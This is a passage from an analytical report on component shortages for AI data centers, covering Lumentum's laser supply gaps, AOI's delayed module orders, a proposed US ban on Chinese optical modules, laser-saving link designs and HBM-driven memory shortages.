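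The two accounts are compatible if EMLs were about 30 percent short and the shortage of pump lasers was larger. The August call supports this reading. When an analyst asked for an update on the "30% plus" imbalance, Hurlston said it had probably not changed for EMLs. He added that Lumentum had fallen much further behind on high-power lasers, but gave no percentage.

These products don't all compete for the same factories. The most common pump lasers, which emit light at 980 nanometers, are made from gallium arsenide, so making more of them doesn't mean making fewer EMLs. But CW lasers and high-power lasers need indium phosphide, as EMLs do.

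| Product | Main use | Gap between demand and supply | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMLs | Modules inside data centers | About 30%, unchanged in August 2026 | More than 50% in units, December quarter 2025 to December quarter 2026 (expected) |
| CW lasers | Modules with a separate modulator | No figure | No figure |
| High-power lasers | Co-packaged optics | "Way behind" in August 2026 | No figure |
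| Pump lasers | Amplifiers on long fiber routes | More than 30% in May 2026 | More than 80% in the year to the June quarter of 2026 |
| Narrow-linewidth lasers | Modules for long fiber routes | Effectively sold out, no figure | More than 130% in the year to the June quarter of 2026 |

### What a 30 percent gap means

Reports on the May call described EML demand as 30 percent above supply, while in July James described supply as 30 percent below demand. If Lumentum can make 100 EMLs, the first description means that customers want 130 and receive 77 percent of what they want. Under the second, they want about 143 and receive 70 percent. Hurlston's answer in August fits both descriptions.

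The wording makes a noticeable difference for a single cluster. The three-tier network for 65,536 accelerators described earlier needs about 1.6 million lasers. A builder that received the average share of its order would be short about 360,000 lasers on the first reading and 470,000 on the second.

If the gap stays at the same percentage while output rises, demand must be growing just as fast. For example, if output in December 2025 is 100, a 30 percent gap puts demand at 130. If output reaches 150 in December 2026 and the gap is still 30 percent, demand has risen to 195. Both have grown by half, and the shortfall has grown from 30 to 45. If demand had risen by only 15 percent, the expansion would have closed the gap. If the 30 percent is instead a share of demand, the expansion would have closed the gap only if demand had grown by no more than 5 percent.

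These numbers assume that the gap will still be 30 percent in December 2026. Hurlston said only that Lumentum would still be well behind demand for EMLs at the end of the year. But the reported gap was already about 30 percent in 2025 and hadn't narrowed by August 2026, so demand has probably grown roughly in line with output. If demand rose by another 50 percent in 2027, Lumentum would have to nearly double its output again to catch up.

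The gap also reflects only what customers request from Lumentum, so it may be larger than the industry's shortage. A module maker can ask both Lumentum and Coherent for the same lasers, or redesign a module around a different type. Wupen Yuen, who runs Lumentum's business units, said in August that customers were choosing whichever light source they could get. A customer that receives only 77 percent of the EMLs it wants may still build every link it planned by using CW lasers for the rest.

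### Who gets the lasers

By February 2026, Lumentum had assigned all its EML capacity through the end of 2027 under long-term supply agreements, according to StatementDog. Lumentum planned to serve customers with agreements first and charge more for additional orders. A module maker without an agreement could expect EMLs from Lumentum before 2028 only if Lumentum produced more than planned or another customer gave up part of its share.

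Production in Japan exceeded expectations, but Lumentum decided to use part of the extra output for CW lasers. It had previously favored EMLs because they earned better margins.

In a sold-out factory, the profit on each wafer matters more than the profit on each laser. Suppose a wafer yields either 6,000 good EMLs at $12 each, or $72,000 in sales, or 10,000 CW lasers at $5 each, for $50,000. If engineers shrink the CW laser by a quarter, the wafer yields about 13,300, worth $67,000. These prices are invented, but they illustrate the change Hurlston described. He said Lumentum had made its CW lasers much smaller and could charge more for them than its competitors did. EMLs still had the better margin, but by far less than before.

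Lumentum also has reasons to serve some customers even when another use of the wafer would earn more. CW lasers are taking a large share of modules that run at 1.6 terabits per second, and a supplier that offered only EMLs would lose those sales. Lumentum's executives expect EMLs to regain share at 3.2 terabits, so the company needs good relations with the same customers to sell both types.

Lumentum also uses the wafers for its own modules. In the first quarter of 2026, it began putting its own CW lasers in the modules it sells to cloud companies, MarketBeat reports. It can't sell those lasers to rival module makers, but it earns the margin on the complete module. Lumentum's published results don't show which customers received less than they asked for. Smaller module makers most likely did, because they have less to offer in return for a long-term agreement.

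Prices have risen, though not enough to balance supply and demand. In February, Lumentum's executives said price increases had a modest effect on revenue and a more noticeable one on margins. This is expected, because if a company with a 40 percent gross margin raises its prices by 5 percent, its revenue rises by 5 percent but its gross profit rises by 12.5 percent. By August, Lumentum had slightly raised the prices of some existing orders, and Hurlston expected its long-term agreements to have more effect on prices later.

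Lumentum could raise prices until customers wanted no more lasers than it could make, but its agreements limit how much it can raise them for existing customers. It also sells to a few large companies, which could respond to much higher prices by switching to designs with fewer lasers or by financing a competitor. By keeping prices lower and rationing its output, Lumentum probably gives up some profit now but protects its later sales.

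### Why links between data centers need other lasers

Optical modules inside a data center usually send light up to a few kilometers. Scale-across links, which connect separate data centers, can be hundreds of kilometers long. The signal loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer of fiber, so only about 2.5 percent of the light remains after 80 kilometers. Operators therefore install an amplifier roughly every 80 kilometers. Each contains a length of fiber with erbium atoms, which a pump laser charges with energy. When the weakened signal passes through, the atoms release this energy as additional light of the same wavelength.

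Long links also use light more efficiently. A typical module inside a data center encodes data only in the light's brightness, but a long-distance module also uses the light's phase, which is the wave's position in its cycle. The receiver reads the phase by comparing the signal with light from a steady laser. If either light's wavelength drifts, the receiver misreads the phase, so these modules need narrow-linewidth lasers, whose light stays very close to a single wavelength.

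The number of pump lasers a company needs depends mainly on how many fibers it uses and how long they are, while the number of narrow-linewidth lasers depends on how much data the fibers carry. For example, two clusters 400 kilometers apart might each have 65,536 accelerators, with 800 gigabits per second of bandwidth per accelerator, and exchange data at 1 percent of one cluster's total bandwidth. If each pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 400 gigabits per second in each direction, the link needs about 20 pairs. With four amplifier sites along the route and one amplifier per fiber at each site, it needs about 160 amplifiers, each with at least one pump laser. It also needs about 2,600 narrow-linewidth lasers across its two ends.

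These numbers are small next to the 1.6 million lasers inside a single cluster, but manufacturers built their capacity for a telecommunications market that rarely needed so much bandwidth between two places. In an extreme example, Hurlston said in August that the connection between two AI sites "could double" the worldwide backbone one hyperscaler had built over the previous decade. He may have meant that the connection could have twice the backbone's capacity, or that it could add as much again. He didn't name the company, so outsiders can't check the comparison.

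Lumentum expects to quadruple its pump laser shipments over several quarters. If demand exceeds supply by 30 percent today, it would have to roughly triple to absorb this output. Lumentum has reduced the risk that it won't by signing agreements with many of its pump laser customers, mostly for three years. StatementDog's transcript describes most of these agreements as "take-or-pay", meaning that the customer pays even if it no longer wants the lasers. Some customers are also helping to pay for the expansion.

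Hurlston put Lumentum's share of the pump laser market at 70 to 80 percent, which leaves customers few alternatives. If Lumentum met 77 percent of the demand for its pump lasers, the other suppliers would have to raise their combined output by roughly 70 to 120 percent to cover the gap. A pump laser shortage at Lumentum is therefore close to an industry-wide shortage, which is less true of its EMLs.

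### A factory for 2028

In February 2026, Lumentum was considering both building a new factory and buying an existing one. On March 26, it announced a 240,000-square-foot indium phosphide plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, on a site it acquired from the chipmaker Qorvo, according to LITE Research. Nvidia's investment in Lumentum earlier that month helped pay for the plant.

Buying the site saved time because it came with a working chip factory, so Lumentum did not have to put up a building and clean rooms. But that factory used gallium arsenide, so Lumentum has to install equipment for indium phosphide, including reactors with long delivery times. It then has to adjust its processes to the new machines, raise the yield and get customers to approve the lasers. Hurlston expects the first revenue in early 2028, almost two years after the announcement, and roughly full output between the end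 of 2028 and 2029.

Greensboro therefore can't relieve the shortage in 2027. Until it starts production, any additional lasers have to come from new machines and better yields at the Japanese plants. Greensboro's first output will arrive just after the period for which Lumentum has already assigned its EMLs, so more lasers should be available to buyers negotiating for 2028. In August, part of the plant's capacity was still uncommitted, and Lumentum was discussing long-term agreements for it with several customers.

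By then, Lumentum may also have a new owner. On November 2, 2026, Marvell agreed to buy it for $115 billion in shares, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn*. The companies expect the deal to close in the first half of 2028 and cite Lumentum's indium phosphide manufacturing as one reason for it. Marvell makes signal-processing chips for optical modules, so the combined company would supply two of the parts module makers need most. It could offer scarce lasers to customers who also buy its chips, although regulators may attach conditions.

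### Growing while sold out

A sold-out factory can still increase its output each quarter. On the day of the Marvell announcement, Lumentum reported revenue of $1.263 billion for the quarter that ended September 26, 2026, up 136.5 percent from a year earlier. Its capacity for optoelectronic products, which include lasers, was still effectively sold out, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026).

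The growth rates in SmartArena's *Lumentum v prvom fiškálnom štvrťroku viac než zdvojnásobil tržby* (2026) can be used to calculate how much each part of the business contributed.

| | Quarter to September 2025 | Quarter to September 2026 | Growth | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, such as laser chips and pump lasers | $379m | $754m | 98.9% | 51% |
| Systems, such as modules and optical switches | $155m | $508m | 228.8% | 49% |
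| Total | $534m | $1,263m | 136.5% | 100% |

Nearly half of the increase came from systems. Lumentum named pump lasers and optical circuit switches as major contributors to its growth. An optical circuit switch redirects light from one fiber to another without turning it into an electrical signal, and Lumentum's version uses tiny mirrors. Neither product depends much on the Japanese plants that make EMLs. Most of Lumentum's growth could therefore have occurred even if EML supply had risen slowly.

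However, Lumentum shipped twice as many laser chips in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, according to MarketBeat. This figure covers several types of chip, so it doesn't conflict with the slower growth of about 50 percent that the company expects for EMLs by December.

Lumentum's revenue probably grew faster than the volume of goods it sold. Its gross margin rose from 34.0 to 51.0 percent over the year to September 2026, which means its cost of sales rose 76 percent, from about $352 million to $619 million. If the average cost per unit had stayed the same, volume would have grown by 76 percent and average revenue per unit by 35 percent. But costs per unit probably fell as yields improved and the company spread its fixed costs over more products, so volume may have grown by more than 76 percent and revenue per unit by less than 35 percent.

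Lumentum's executives attributed the higher margin in the June quarter to higher prices, a shift toward more expensive products, and fuller use of its factories. Hurlston thought the mix of products had mattered more than prices. Revenue from modules for cloud companies rose by more than 173 percent in the fiscal year to June 2026 because Lumentum sold more of them, even though average prices fell, according to Pulse 2.0's *Lumentum Cloud Transceiver Revenue Jumps More Than 173%*. Lumentum could charge a premium for lasers in the same period, which suggests that lasers were scarcer than the capacity to assemble modules.

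The latest quarter also gives a slight sign that capacity was holding back components. According to Semiconductor Today, Lumentum expected in August that components would provide about half of the revenue growth from the June to the September quarter, but they provided about 41 percent. Components revenue grew by 16 percent over the three months, after 20 and 22 percent in the two previous quarters, while systems revenue grew by 42 percent. One quarter is weak evidence, and demand for components may have grown less than expected. But Uko (2026), in *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom*, still described indium phosphide as tightly constrained at the end of November.

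The mix of products also affects how much data the lasers can carry. In the June quarter, EMLs that run at 200 gigabits per second brought in a little over a quarter of Lumentum's EML revenue, and most of the rest came from 100-gigabit EMLs. If the faster laser costs twice as much, it made up about one in seven EMLs sold. Lumentum expects 200-gigabit lasers to make up at least half of its EML shipments by the middle of 2027. This change alone would raise the average capacity per EML by about 31 percent, so the bandwidth that Lumentum's EMLs add to AI clusters should grow considerably faster than the number of EMLs it ships.

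## Optical modules: unfilled orders, a proposed US ban and designs that need fewer lasers

Many of Lumentum's laser chips go to companies that build optical modules, which can run short of other parts even when they have enough lasers. Applied Optoelectronics (2026), an American module maker usually called AOI, described such a case on its August 2026 earnings call. AOI makes its own lasers, but it could promise a large cloud company less than half of an order for its fastest modules by the requested date.

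AOI is a small supplier. Chinese companies make most of the world's optical modules, and the US government is considering a ban on their new models. The shortage and the possible ban both give buyers a reason to look for designs that need fewer scarce parts.

### An order AOI could fill only in part

In the first half of 2026, a hyperscaler ordered more than $200 million of 1.6-terabit modules from AOI and wanted all of them by the end of the year. On a call in August, chief executive Thompson Lin could commit to delivering only $70 million to $80 million in the fourth quarter, or at most 40 percent of the order. He hoped to deliver the rest by the second quarter of 2027. But finance chief Stefan Murry said on the same call that he expected to ship most of the order in the fourth quarter.

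Figures from the call also allow a rough estimate of how many modules were ordered. Lin said the customer was discussing more than 500,000 modules a month, worth $300 million to $350 million, by the end of 2027. That implies a price of $600 to $700 per module, about half the $1,200 that Wang and colleagues assumed in their estimate of network costs. At $650 each, the order was for about 308,000 modules, of which AOI could promise about 115,000 by December. In a three-tier network with six modules per accelerator, the rest would connect about 32,000 accelerators.

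AOI expected to become the customer's fourth approved supplier of 1.6-terabit modules, so the other three may have supplied some or all of those that AOI didn't.

Lin blamed the delay on a shortage of signal-processing chips and transimpedance amplifiers, which convert the current from a light detector into a voltage that the signal processor can use. AOI was paying some suppliers extra fees, which reduced its margin. The customer also hadn't finished testing the modules in August, so AOI could not have shipped them much earlier even if it had every part.

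AOI expected a shortage of switches to reduce its third-quarter revenue by $20 million to $25 million. Its slower, 100-gigabit modules were not scarce, but one customer couldn't get enough switches to use them with, which AOI attributed to the memory shortage.

### What "20 to 40 percent" refers to

Lin also said on the call that customer demand was 20 to 40 percent higher than AOI could supply. A Korean news report on optical shortages, *GPU는 쌓이는데 연결할 게 없어…AI 시대 귀해진 '광통신'* (권, 2026), interprets this as a comparison with current supply. On that reading, AOI was meeting 71 to 83 percent of demand.

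However, Lin made the remark just after forecasting that AOI would sell $471 million of data center modules a month by the middle of 2027. He then said even this would not be enough. If he was comparing demand with that forecast, customers wanted $565 million to $660 million of modules a month. AOI's data center revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $52 million a month, so demand would be more than ten times what AOI was delivering. The transcript is too garbled to tell which comparison he meant.

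Either figure could include orders that customers have also placed elsewhere. The market researcher LightCounting found in August that shortages had pushed cloud companies to use five to seven suppliers of fast optical components instead of two or three, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* (2026). If a buyer needs 100,000 modules but asks five suppliers for 30,000 each, its requests total 150,000. Each supplier could truthfully report that it can't meet its customers' requests, even if the suppliers together can make all the modules that buyers need.

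### Capacity targets and actual output

AOI planned to raise its monthly capacity for 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules from about 200,000 in August to more than 650,000 by the end of 2026. It expected to reach 930,000 by the end of 2027, with more than half of the output coming from Texas. It can make both types of module on the same production lines.

These targets describe what the lines could make if they had every part and ran at full speed. AOI's revenue from 800-gigabit modules was $12.8 million in the second quarter. At an illustrative price of $400 each, that is about 11,000 modules a month, while AOI's stated capacity was close to 100,000 a month when the quarter began. Some of the new lines may have been waiting for customer approval or making other products, but most of the difference was probably due to a shortage of chips and to equipment that was not yet running smoothly.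 Tripling the number of lines would not triple shipments unless the supply of chips grew too.

AOI has also missed earlier targets. In November 2025, it aimed for 100,000 800-gigabit modules a month by year-end, according to Converge Digest's *AOI Boosts Q3 Revenue 82%, Targets 100K 800G Units Monthly by Year-End* (2025). At the end of March 2026, it was still slightly below that number, even counting 1.6-terabit capacity.

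AOI reported another delay with its November 2026 results, lowering its year-end target from 650,000 to "over 500,000" modules a month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Applied Optoelectronics (AAOI) Returns to GAAP Profit on AI Transceiver Surge* (2026). Construction delays and a lack of electrical power had slowed its expansion in the United States. AOI also raised its target for the end of 2027 to more than a million modules a month.

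Its revenue nevertheless rose 127.5 percent from a year earlier to $269.9 million, and data center revenue more than tripled to $155.6 million. For the fourth quarter, AOI forecast total revenue of $385 million to $420 million, below the more than $500 million that Lin had expected in August. At the midpoint of the new forecast, revenue for 2026 would be about $1.02 billion, compared with the $1.1 billion that AOI had expected three months before.

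Customers seem willing to accept that risk. On November 24, AOI announced that a hyperscaler had agreed to buy at least $1.5 billion of 800-gigabit modules in 2027 and $0.7 billion of lasers in 2028 and 2029, according to Semiconductor Today's *AOI announces multi-year long-term agreement with tier-1 hyperscale data-center customer*. At $400 each, that is about 310,000 modules a month, more than half the capacity AOI hopes to have at the end of 2026. The customer didn't agree to provide capital for the expansion. Murry said the customer's demand could exceed $10 billion over four years, but the agreement commits it to buying $2.2 billion.

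### A market that doubled in a year

AOI's growth is small compared with that of the market leader, China's Innolight. Innolight's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 27.8 billion yuan ($4.17 billion), up 172 percent from a year earlier, according to DIGITIMES's *Zhongji InnoLight revenue and profit more than double in 3Q26* (2026). The increase of about $2.6 billion was nearly ten times AOI's total revenue for the quarter. Shipments of 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules drove the growth, so Innolight must have obtained large numbers of the chips that AOI lacked.

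Bank of America estimated in August that the world market for optical modules would grow from less than $13 billion in 2025 to $26 billion in 2026, as 권 reports. The same article gives Innolight a market share of 27 percent. Innolight's third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $16.7 billion a year, or 64 percent of a $26 billion market, so the two figures can't both describe the market in late 2026. Either the market is much larger than the bank expected, Innolight's share is much higher than 27 percent, or the two sources define the market differently. In any of these cases, supply has probably grown at least as fast as the bank's estimate suggests.

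That growth doesn't rule out a serious shortage. Yu (2026), in *Zhongji Innolight's 1.6T surge shows AI networking is becoming next hyperscaler bottleneck*, describes optical links as an emerging constraint equal to GPUs, memory and power. 권 also mentions an unattributed estimate that supply of some fast modules falls short of demand by as much as 60 percent. AOI's 1.6-terabit order shows a gap of about that size, but only for one customer, one supplier and one quarter, so it can't be generalized to the whole market.

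Estimates of the Chinese companies' combined share also vary. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts it at 56 percent of the world market, while *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports two-thirds of global supply. At either share, other suppliers could not quickly replace the Chinese companies.

### The proposed ban on new Chinese modules

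In early August 2026, news outlets reported that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was considering a ban on new Chinese-made optical modules for data centers. The FCC's authority extends beyond communications because most electronic devices can interfere with radio signals, so manufacturers must go through an FCC authorization procedure before selling a new model in the United States.

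The FCC also keeps a list of equipment and suppliers that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, including the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. The Secure Equipment Act of 2021 bars the FCC from authorizing new equipment on this list. In July 2026, the agency voted to also bar sales of devices that contain key hardware from such companies, as CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026) reports.

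A ban on optical modules would probably rely on the same powers, which would explain its reported scope. Li (2026), in *US weighs Chinese optical transceiver ban*, describes a ban on new models. This suggests that data centers could keep their existing modules and continue to buy already authorized models. The effect would then grow over several years as new models replace old ones.

Shortages could make the effect of the proposed ban grow faster. A module maker that can't get its usual signal-processing chip may redesign the module around another one. If the FCC treats the redesigned module as a new model, a Chinese supplier would lose this workaround.

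*US reportedly expands AI infrastructure security push* (Chen, 2026) describes the restriction as part of a wider effort to reduce reliance on Chinese technology in critical digital infrastructure. One of the two main concerns behind such a policy is tampering. Every module carries all the data on its link and contains a small controller with its own software. Stealing that data would be difficult, since the module has no outside connection of its own and software can encrypt the traffic. Sabotage would be easier, and an attacker who could disable thousands of modules at once would do far more damage than the single fault that briefly slowed a 50,000-GPU training run.

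The other concern is that the US depends on China for optical modules. China already restricts exports of indium phosphide, and it could do the same with finished modules during a political conflict. A ban would make the US less vulnerable to a future shortage, but it would cause a smaller one now by cutting off some of the supply when there is little spare capacity elsewhere.

Industry warnings focus on this second point. Li (2026) writes in *US optical transceiver ban risks slowing AI data center build-out* that a ban could delay clusters and leave GPUs unused before Western suppliers have enough capacity. Seamus Grady, chief executive of Fabrinet, which assembles optical products for other companies, told investors that restrictions could be an opportunity for Fabrinet but that a sudden cutoff could disrupt the whole optical industry. His warning is somewhat more credible because Fabrinet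 would gain customers from a ban.

Microsoft has lobbied against the proposed ban, and an industry group has warned that it could halt data center construction, according to *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear* (Tom's Hardware). The group's warning seems exaggerated if the ban covers only new models.

As of December 2026, the ban still appears to be only a proposal, with no public date for a decision, and the FCC could change or withdraw it. On October 29, the agency tightened its authorization process by voting to block Chinese laboratories from testing equipment for the US market (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment*). Module makers that use these laboratories may need to move their tests, which could slow new models even without a ban.

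The proposal has already affected investors and buyers. *Chinese optical suppliers confront FCC threat after US$19.1B sell-off* (Li, 2026) reports that shares in Chinese optical suppliers lost $19.1 billion in value and that the companies tried to reassure shareholders. Lin said early feedback from AOI's customers pointed to larger orders for American-made modules. Under its November agreement, AOI must ship an agreed number of them from the first quarter of 2027.

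### How much supply a ban would expose

Innolight earned 61.7 percent of its revenue in the United States in the first quarter of 2026. If that share is typical of Chinese module makers, and they supply 56 to 67 percent of the world market, then a US ban could affect at most about 35 to 41 percent of world supply, the portion that Chinese makers sell to US customers.

The actual share would be smaller at first. *US curbs on Chinese data-center optics open orders to non-China suppliers* (Liu, 2026) names Innolight and Eoptolink as two of the exposed companies, but both also have factories in Thailand. If the rule applies to the place of manufacture and half of their US sales come from factories outside China, the exposed share falls to between 17 and 21 percent. If only a quarter of the modules sold in the first year are new models, it falls further, to 4 or 5 percent. With the same proportion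 of new models, a rule that covered Chinese companies wherever they manufacture would expose 9 to 10 percent in the first year. The half and the quarter are guesses, but they show that the definition of "Chinese-made" could double the effect of the ban.

Replacing all of this supply would take years. It is worth $9 billion to $11 billion a year, or 35 to 41 percent of a $26 billion market. AOI's forecast for mid-2027 comes to $5.7 billion a year, nine times its recent sales. Customers had already booked all of AOI's capacity through the second quarter of 2027 when news of the proposed ban broke, and Lin thought the company could add more in the third quarter at the earliest.

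Modules made in America also depend partly on China. Three of the seven companies that supply AOI with indium phosphide wafers are Chinese. Moving assembly to Texas reduces the risk of tampering but only partly removes the dependence on Chinese materials.

### Designs that need fewer scarce parts

Builders can reduce their need for scarce parts by designing each link differently. Several such designs are already on sale, but most increase demand for some other part.

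| Design | What it saves | Readiness in late 2026 | What becomes scarcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon photonics | EMLs, and half or more of the lasers | Mass production | CW lasers, silicon photonic chips |
| Modules without a signal processor | Signal-processing chips | Limited use, mainly at 100 gigabits per lane | High-quality amplifier chips |
| Active copper cables | Modules on short links | Mass production | Signal-processing chips for cables |
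| Co-packaged optics | Plug-in modules and their signal processors | First products, with large deployments expected in 2028 | High-power lasers |
| Optical circuit switches | Top-tier switches and some modules | Mass production | Optical switch components |

### Sharing one laser among several lanes

A fast module splits its data into several parallel streams called lanes. A conventional 1.6-terabit module has eight lanes of 200 gigabits, each with its own EML.

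In a silicon photonics module, a silicon chip splits the light of one continuous-wave (CW) laser among several lanes, and a modulator on each lane adds the data. One laser can serve two or four lanes, so a 1.6-terabit module, which has eight lanes, needs either four lasers or two.

| Laser design | Lasers per 1.6-terabit module | Lasers for 65,536 accelerators in the three-tier network described earlier |
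|---|---|---|
| One EML per lane | 8 | 1,572,864 |
| One CW laser per two lanes | 4 | 786,432 |
| One CW laser per four lanes | 2 | 393,216 |

A laser's power limits how many lanes can share it. According to Lin, a 1.6-terabit module uses CW lasers of about 100 milliwatts. If the chip divides this light among four lanes, each receives 25 milliwatts. If the connections and the modulator then lose 90 percent of that, 2.5 milliwatts per lane reach the fiber. Using eight lanes would halve this, and the receiver might no longer read the signal reliably. A stronger laser would help, but it is larger and harder to make.

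Sharing a laser also works only if all the lanes use the same wavelength, which usually means each lane has its own fiber. Some modules save cable by combining four wavelengths on a single fiber, but they still need a laser for each wavelength.

Silicon photonics, already in mass production, has eased the shortage of EMLs by giving buyers an alternative. Indium phosphide is still scarce, because the CW lasers used in silicon photonics need it too. Lumentum expects demand for both types of laser to rise considerably through 2027, according to 鲍's *Lumentum电话会*, a Chinese account of the company's August 2026 earnings call. Module makers also need silicon photonic chips, which relatively few chip factories can make.

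### Leaving out the signal processor or the light

Another design, called linear pluggable optics, leaves out the signal-processing chip, one of the two parts that held up AOI's order. Circuits already in the switch chip correct signal distortion for the whole link instead. Removing the signal-processing chip also saves most of the module's electricity.

The drawback is that without a signal processor in each module to clean up the signal at every stage, the switch chip has to correct errors from its own circuit board, both modules and the fiber at once. The remaining parts must therefore distort the signal very little, and an operator may have trouble identifying which company's part caused a fault. These problems are manageable at 100 gigabits per lane but much harder at 200, where AOI's shortage was worst. Some companies compromise by keeping the signal processor only on the transmitting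 side, which saves part of the chip and some of the power.

This design also needs better transimpedance amplifiers, and AOI was short of those as well. According to IEEE ComSoc, growth accelerated in the second quarter of 2026 at Macom, which makes amplifiers, and MaxLinear, which makes signal processors.

On short links, builders can use copper cables instead of optics. An ordinary copper cable at these speeds works over two or three meters at most. An active copper cable has a chip at each end that restores the signal, which extends the distance to several meters, enough to reach a switch a few racks away. If active cables connected half of the accelerators in the three-tier example to their first switch, builders would need 65,536 fewer modules, a sixth of the total.

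Credo, a leading maker of these cables, reported revenue of $407 million in its third fiscal quarter, which ended around January 2026. That was more than triple the figure a year earlier, so buyers were already using copper where they could. These cables also need signal-processing chips, although simpler ones than optical modules use. The cables can't replace optical modules on links between distant rows of racks, which make up most of the optical links in a large cluster.

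### Moving the optics next to the chip

Co-packaged optics puts the optical parts in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal then travels only a few millimeters, so it doesn't need a separate signal processor to repair it. The lasers usually sit in a replaceable unit at the front of the switch because they are sensitive to heat and more likely to fail than the other parts.

Nvidia planned to launch its first Ethernet switches of this kind in the second half of 2026, according to 권, but Lumentum doesn't expect demand for the necessary lasers to rise sharply until the second half of 2027, before its main customer begins large-scale deployment in 2028. Lumentum's other customers currently favor near-packaged optics, in which the optical parts sit on the circuit board beside the chip. 鲍 reports that Yuen expects these products in 2027 or 2028. Neither design will do much to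 relieve the shortage of modules before then.

Both could make the shortage of lasers worse. Lin said that a laser for co-packaged optics produces 300 milliwatts, compared with 70 in an 800-gigabit module and 100 in a 1.6-terabit one. But the chip is about six times as large, and more of the chips fail. Compared with the 100-milliwatt laser, it produces three times the light from six times the area, so each milliwatt takes twice as much indium phosphide, even before counting the extra failures. Compared with the 70-milliwatt laser, each milliwatt takes about 1.4 times as much. A builder may therefore need fewer lasers but more wafers.

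Lin estimated that the industry would need eight to ten times its present laser capacity to supply the market for co-packaged optics. He sells these lasers and is raising money to build factories for them, so his estimate is likely high. Still, Lumentum is also far behind on orders for high-power lasers. AOI plans to make about 400,000 external laser units a month in 2028, and new laser production takes about two years from ordering the equipment to shipping in volume.

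Some of this demand adds to existing demand for optics. Accelerators within a rack still communicate mostly over copper links, which use no lasers. As optical parts move closer to the accelerators, they begin to replace these links too. Hurlston described the market for near-packaged optics as entirely additional to Lumentum's existing business.

### Switching light directly

An optical circuit switch only redirects light, using mirrors or similar parts, so it needs no optical modules of its own and doesn't have to be replaced when the data rate rises.

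In the three-tier example, each accelerator needs six modules, one of which is on a top-tier switch. Replacing the top tier with optical circuit switches removes that module, so the total number of modules falls from 393,216 to 327,680. The change also removes 1,024 of the 5,120 ordinary switches. With one EML per lane, the cluster would need about 262,000 fewer lasers.

The mirrors take milliseconds to move, while an ordinary switch can send each packet to a different destination within about a microsecond. Optical circuit switches therefore suit traffic that follows a fixed pattern for a while, such as the exchanges in a long training run. They work less well when many users share a cluster and the traffic changes constantly.

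Google has used such switches in its TPU clusters for several years, and other companies are now buying them too. Lumentum expected more than $100 million in revenue from them in the quarter to September 2026. By August it had overcome one supply bottleneck for these switches, but 鲍 reports that it was still short of some components and couldn't fully meet demand for its modules and optical switches.

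These switches can also reduce the laser savings from silicon photonics. Each fiber takes up a port, so builders prefer modules that put several wavelengths on one fiber. These modules need a separate laser for each wavelength. In the example, a module with four 200-gigabit lanes would need four lasers instead of one or two. If the builder had to use such modules for all top-tier links, the extra lasers could cancel out the savings from the modules it removed.

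## Memory, chips and circuit boards, and the buyers who wait longest

AOI lost sales in the third quarter of 2026 because a customer couldn't get enough switches, which AOI traced to a memory shortage. Switches and servers also need chips from contract factories, large circuit boards and thousands of capacitors. Makers of phones, PCs, cars and telecom equipment buy the same parts, often from the same factories. AI companies can therefore get more of these parts by waiting for suppliers to expand or by outbidding other buyers. Outbidding is faster, but it stops working once there are no other buyers left to outbid.

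### Why a cheap part can hold up an expensive switch

A manufacturer can't ship a switch until it has every part. Suppose a switch has 200 kinds of parts, and the factory has each kind in stock 99.5 percent of the time. If shortages occur independently, the factory has the complete set only 37 percent of the time. Manufacturers normally hold spare stock to avoid this problem, but that becomes harder when many parts run short at once.

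In June 2026, *Networking demand stays resilient in 3Q26* (Jing, 2026) reported that scarcer and more expensive memory and passive components (simple parts such as capacitors and resistors) had begun to disrupt network equipment buyers' purchasing schedules. Three weeks later, *Networking demand remains resilient, but component shortages threaten shipment schedules* (Jing, 2026) added circuit boards to the list and reported significantly longer lead times.

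### How memory for accelerators displaces other memory

The processor that runs a switch's software uses DRAM, the fast memory that holds data while a machine is running, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. A switch needs much less of both than a server does, but it can't work without them.

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM. They also make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside an accelerator's processor. HBM chips are larger than ordinary DRAM chips of the same capacity because they need room for thousands of vertical connections, and a single bad chip can ruin a stack. Micron has estimated that HBM takes about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory.

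Moving wafers to HBM can therefore shrink the total supply of memory even while factories expand. Suppose the industry processes 100 wafers a month and uses 10 of them for HBM. A year later it processes 110 a month and uses a quarter of them, or 27.5, for HBM. The number left for ordinary DRAM falls 8 percent, from 90 to 82.5. Total output in bits falls about 2 percent, because each HBM wafer yields only a third as much memory as an ordinary DRAM wafer. Better manufacturing raises the number of bits per wafer every year, which offsets some of this loss.

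Besides HBM, AI servers need large amounts of ordinary DRAM for their main processors, which also takes wafers from switches and PCs. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market-research firm whose price surveys the industry follows closely, found that DRAM makers were still moving their most advanced production to high-performance server products in the fourth quarter, according to 界面新闻's *机构：AI服务器增量需求支撑第四季度存储器合约价涨势* (2026).

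### Memory prices, output and new factories

DRAM contract prices were still rising at the end of 2026, but more slowly. TrendForce described the DRAM shortage as extreme in July, according to TechNews 科技新報's *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026). The table combines this survey with TrendForce forecasts from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) and 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026).

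| Quarter | Forecast change in DRAM prices | Forecast change in NAND flash prices |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026 | +13 to 18% | — |
| Q4 2026 | +10 to 15% | +15 to 20% |
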